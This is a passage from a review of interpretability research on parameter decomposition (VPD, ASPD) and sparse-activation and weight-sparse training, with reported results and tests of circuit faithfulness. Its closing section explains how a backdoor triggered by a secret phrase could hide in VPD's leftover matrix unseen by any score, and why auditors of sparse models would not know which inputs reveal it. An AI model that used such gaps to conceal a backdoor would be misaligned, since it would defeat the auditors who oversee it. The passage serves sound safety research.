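VPD needs data at every stage. It trains on ordinary text, and the network that estimates importance takes the activations from all layers at once as input. With the published settings, this network has roughly 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps explain. Because the network is not itself interpretable, VPD makes it easier to identify which pieces matter on a given text than to explain why they matter.

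### Parameter decomposition in larger models

Bushnaq and colleagues have so far applied VPD only to small models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) applies another method, ASPD, to models as large as Qwen-3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. ASPD trains a sparse autoencoder together with a set of rank-one pieces of a weight matrix. Each latent in the autoencoder switches on one piece, and the active pieces are trained to reproduce the matrix's output.

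A comparison of ASPD with VPD used one matrix from each of three models, the largest of which was Qwen-3-8B. A language model saw five examples and had to pick the one that did not belong to a piece. On a matrix from Gemma 2 2B, it was right 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, the same rate as guessing. VPD's pieces also overlapped much more in the tokens that activated them. Checking the matrix's output directly, rather than the whole model's output, seems to make training easier in deep networks, since adding this check to VPD improved it too.

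Cao and colleagues also decomposed weights from attention heads in several layers and linked the pieces into a circuit for sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John. The pieces matched steps researchers already knew about, such as detecting a repeated name.

However, ASPD does not require the pieces to add up to the weights or to withstand independent ablations, two requirements that helped set parameter decomposition apart. Cao and colleagues tried both and found that the effects were mixed or negative. Bushnaq and colleagues credit the ablation requirement with preventing pieces from splitting. Cao and colleagues also show that a transcoder is a special case of their framework, so their method may share the weaknesses of learned dictionaries, including that the researcher chooses the number of pieces.

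### Training models with sparse activations

The remaining approach is to change the model. Besides bilinear layers, researchers have tried to discourage neurons from sharing features during training. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues introduced an activation function called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

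With two neurons, the input $(4, 0)$ becomes about $(3.9, 0)$, while $(2, 2)$ becomes $(1, 1)$. A signal loses half its strength when it is spread over both neurons but almost none when it is on one. This favours putting each feature on its own neuron. More neurons did respond to a single recognisable concept, with no loss of performance. But Korznikov and colleagues note that lower activity can also hide the other things a neuron responds to.

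The five-layer model of Korznikov and colleagues instead sets a hard limit on the number of active neurons. Given descriptions of these neurons, a language model could tell examples that activate a neuron from examples that don't 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. To reach that loss with only eight active neurons, the limited model needed eight times as many neurons in each layer as the ordinary one.

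The researchers then trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate the sparse one. Each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons, as would be expected if ordinary neurons compress a larger set of sparse units. But the researchers had supplied the sparse units themselves.

### Training models with sparse weights

Sparse activations still leave each neuron connected to the whole residual stream. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. They could then widen the model without adding nonzero weights, giving features more room to have their own neurons. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao explains that weight sparsity guarantees sparse interactions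 without interference weights, if one treats the neurons and the coordinates of the stream as the features.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many neurons and other units as possible by freezing them at their average values. The remaining circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with the same overall loss.

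The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines the type of closing mark. Across the whole model, the main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections, so a researcher could hope to find it without knowing the task in advance. Two other circuits in the study have more connections to the rest of the model and would be harder to find this way.

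Small circuits are easier to read, but a correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence that the reading is right. The circuit that closes nested lists estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal from open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did fail to close the second bracket when given long lists. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, so those models may use a similar method.

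Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both in training and in use. For a given total size, making the weights sparser also made predictions worse. Wider models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect the approach to produce a frontier model.

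They therefore also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model at every layer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

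### Checking the sparse circuits

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. The circuits were usually smaller than those in dense models, as Gao and colleagues had reported, but some did not match what the models were doing.

In one test, Drori replaced the task of choosing "he" or "she" with a meaningless one, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The pruning procedure still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 units compared with about 10 for the real task. If pruning can find a circuit for something the model never learned, finding a circuit does not establish that the model uses it.

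In another test, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" in sentences with two names. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man and a woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the wrong name and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was still right 81% of the time when both people were of the same sex, so it must usually have used the right name. Many of the pruned circuits got these same-sex sentences wrong almost every time.

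Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. Drori's experiments also set removed units to zero, and freezing them at their averages, as Gao and colleagues did, may produce more faithful circuits. A researcher who had seen similar failures with parameter decomposition recommends, in a reply to the post, removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of units, as SPD and VPD do. Nobody has reported whether sparse models still have much smaller circuits under that test.

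In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) try to explain one weight at a time, without choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, find the tokens whose predictions change most, and have a language model write short Python functions that describe when the weight matters. Then they restore the weight only where a function applies. A function passes if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, if restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and if the function applies to no more than half of all tokens.

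| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The two models trained on stories have the same architecture, so the difference between 9.6% and 1.5% is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to explain. Most of the remaining weights in the sparse models have no reliable explanation. The explanations also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

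### What the methods list and what they leave out

The approaches produce different kinds of lists, and they have reached models of very different sizes:

| Method | What it lists | What it needs | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders | Latents, each with an input and an output direction | Activations on text | Anthropic's commercial models |
| VPD | Rank-one pieces of all the decomposed matrices | Text, activations and the model's outputs | 67 million parameters |
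| ASPD | Rank-one pieces of the chosen matrices | Activations on text | Eight billion parameters (one matrix in the comparison with VPD) |
| Weight-sparse training | Neurons and nonzero connections | A newly trained model, and examples of a task | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

Transcoders and VPD also differ in where they leave the part they don't explain. Transcoders leave it in error terms, which researchers can measure on each prompt but not interpret. VPD leaves it in a leftover matrix for each layer's weights, equal to the original matrix minus the sum of the pieces. Training treats this leftover matrix as unneeded on every input. If a model had a backdoor triggered only by a secret phrase that never occurred in the text used for the decomposition, the weights responsible could stay in the leftover matrix without affecting any of the scores.

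A weight-sparse model has no such remainder, because every connection is in the file, including those that ordinary text never uses. But finding out what a connection does still requires running the model on inputs, and an auditor looking for a backdoor would not know which inputs to try.

Gao et al. and Bushnaq et al. both suggest reducing the computation required by covering less of a model's behaviour. For example, one could train a sparse counterpart of a large model only on situations that involve deception, or decompose only the weights that matter for a chosen set of texts. Someone would have to decide beforehand which situations are relevant.
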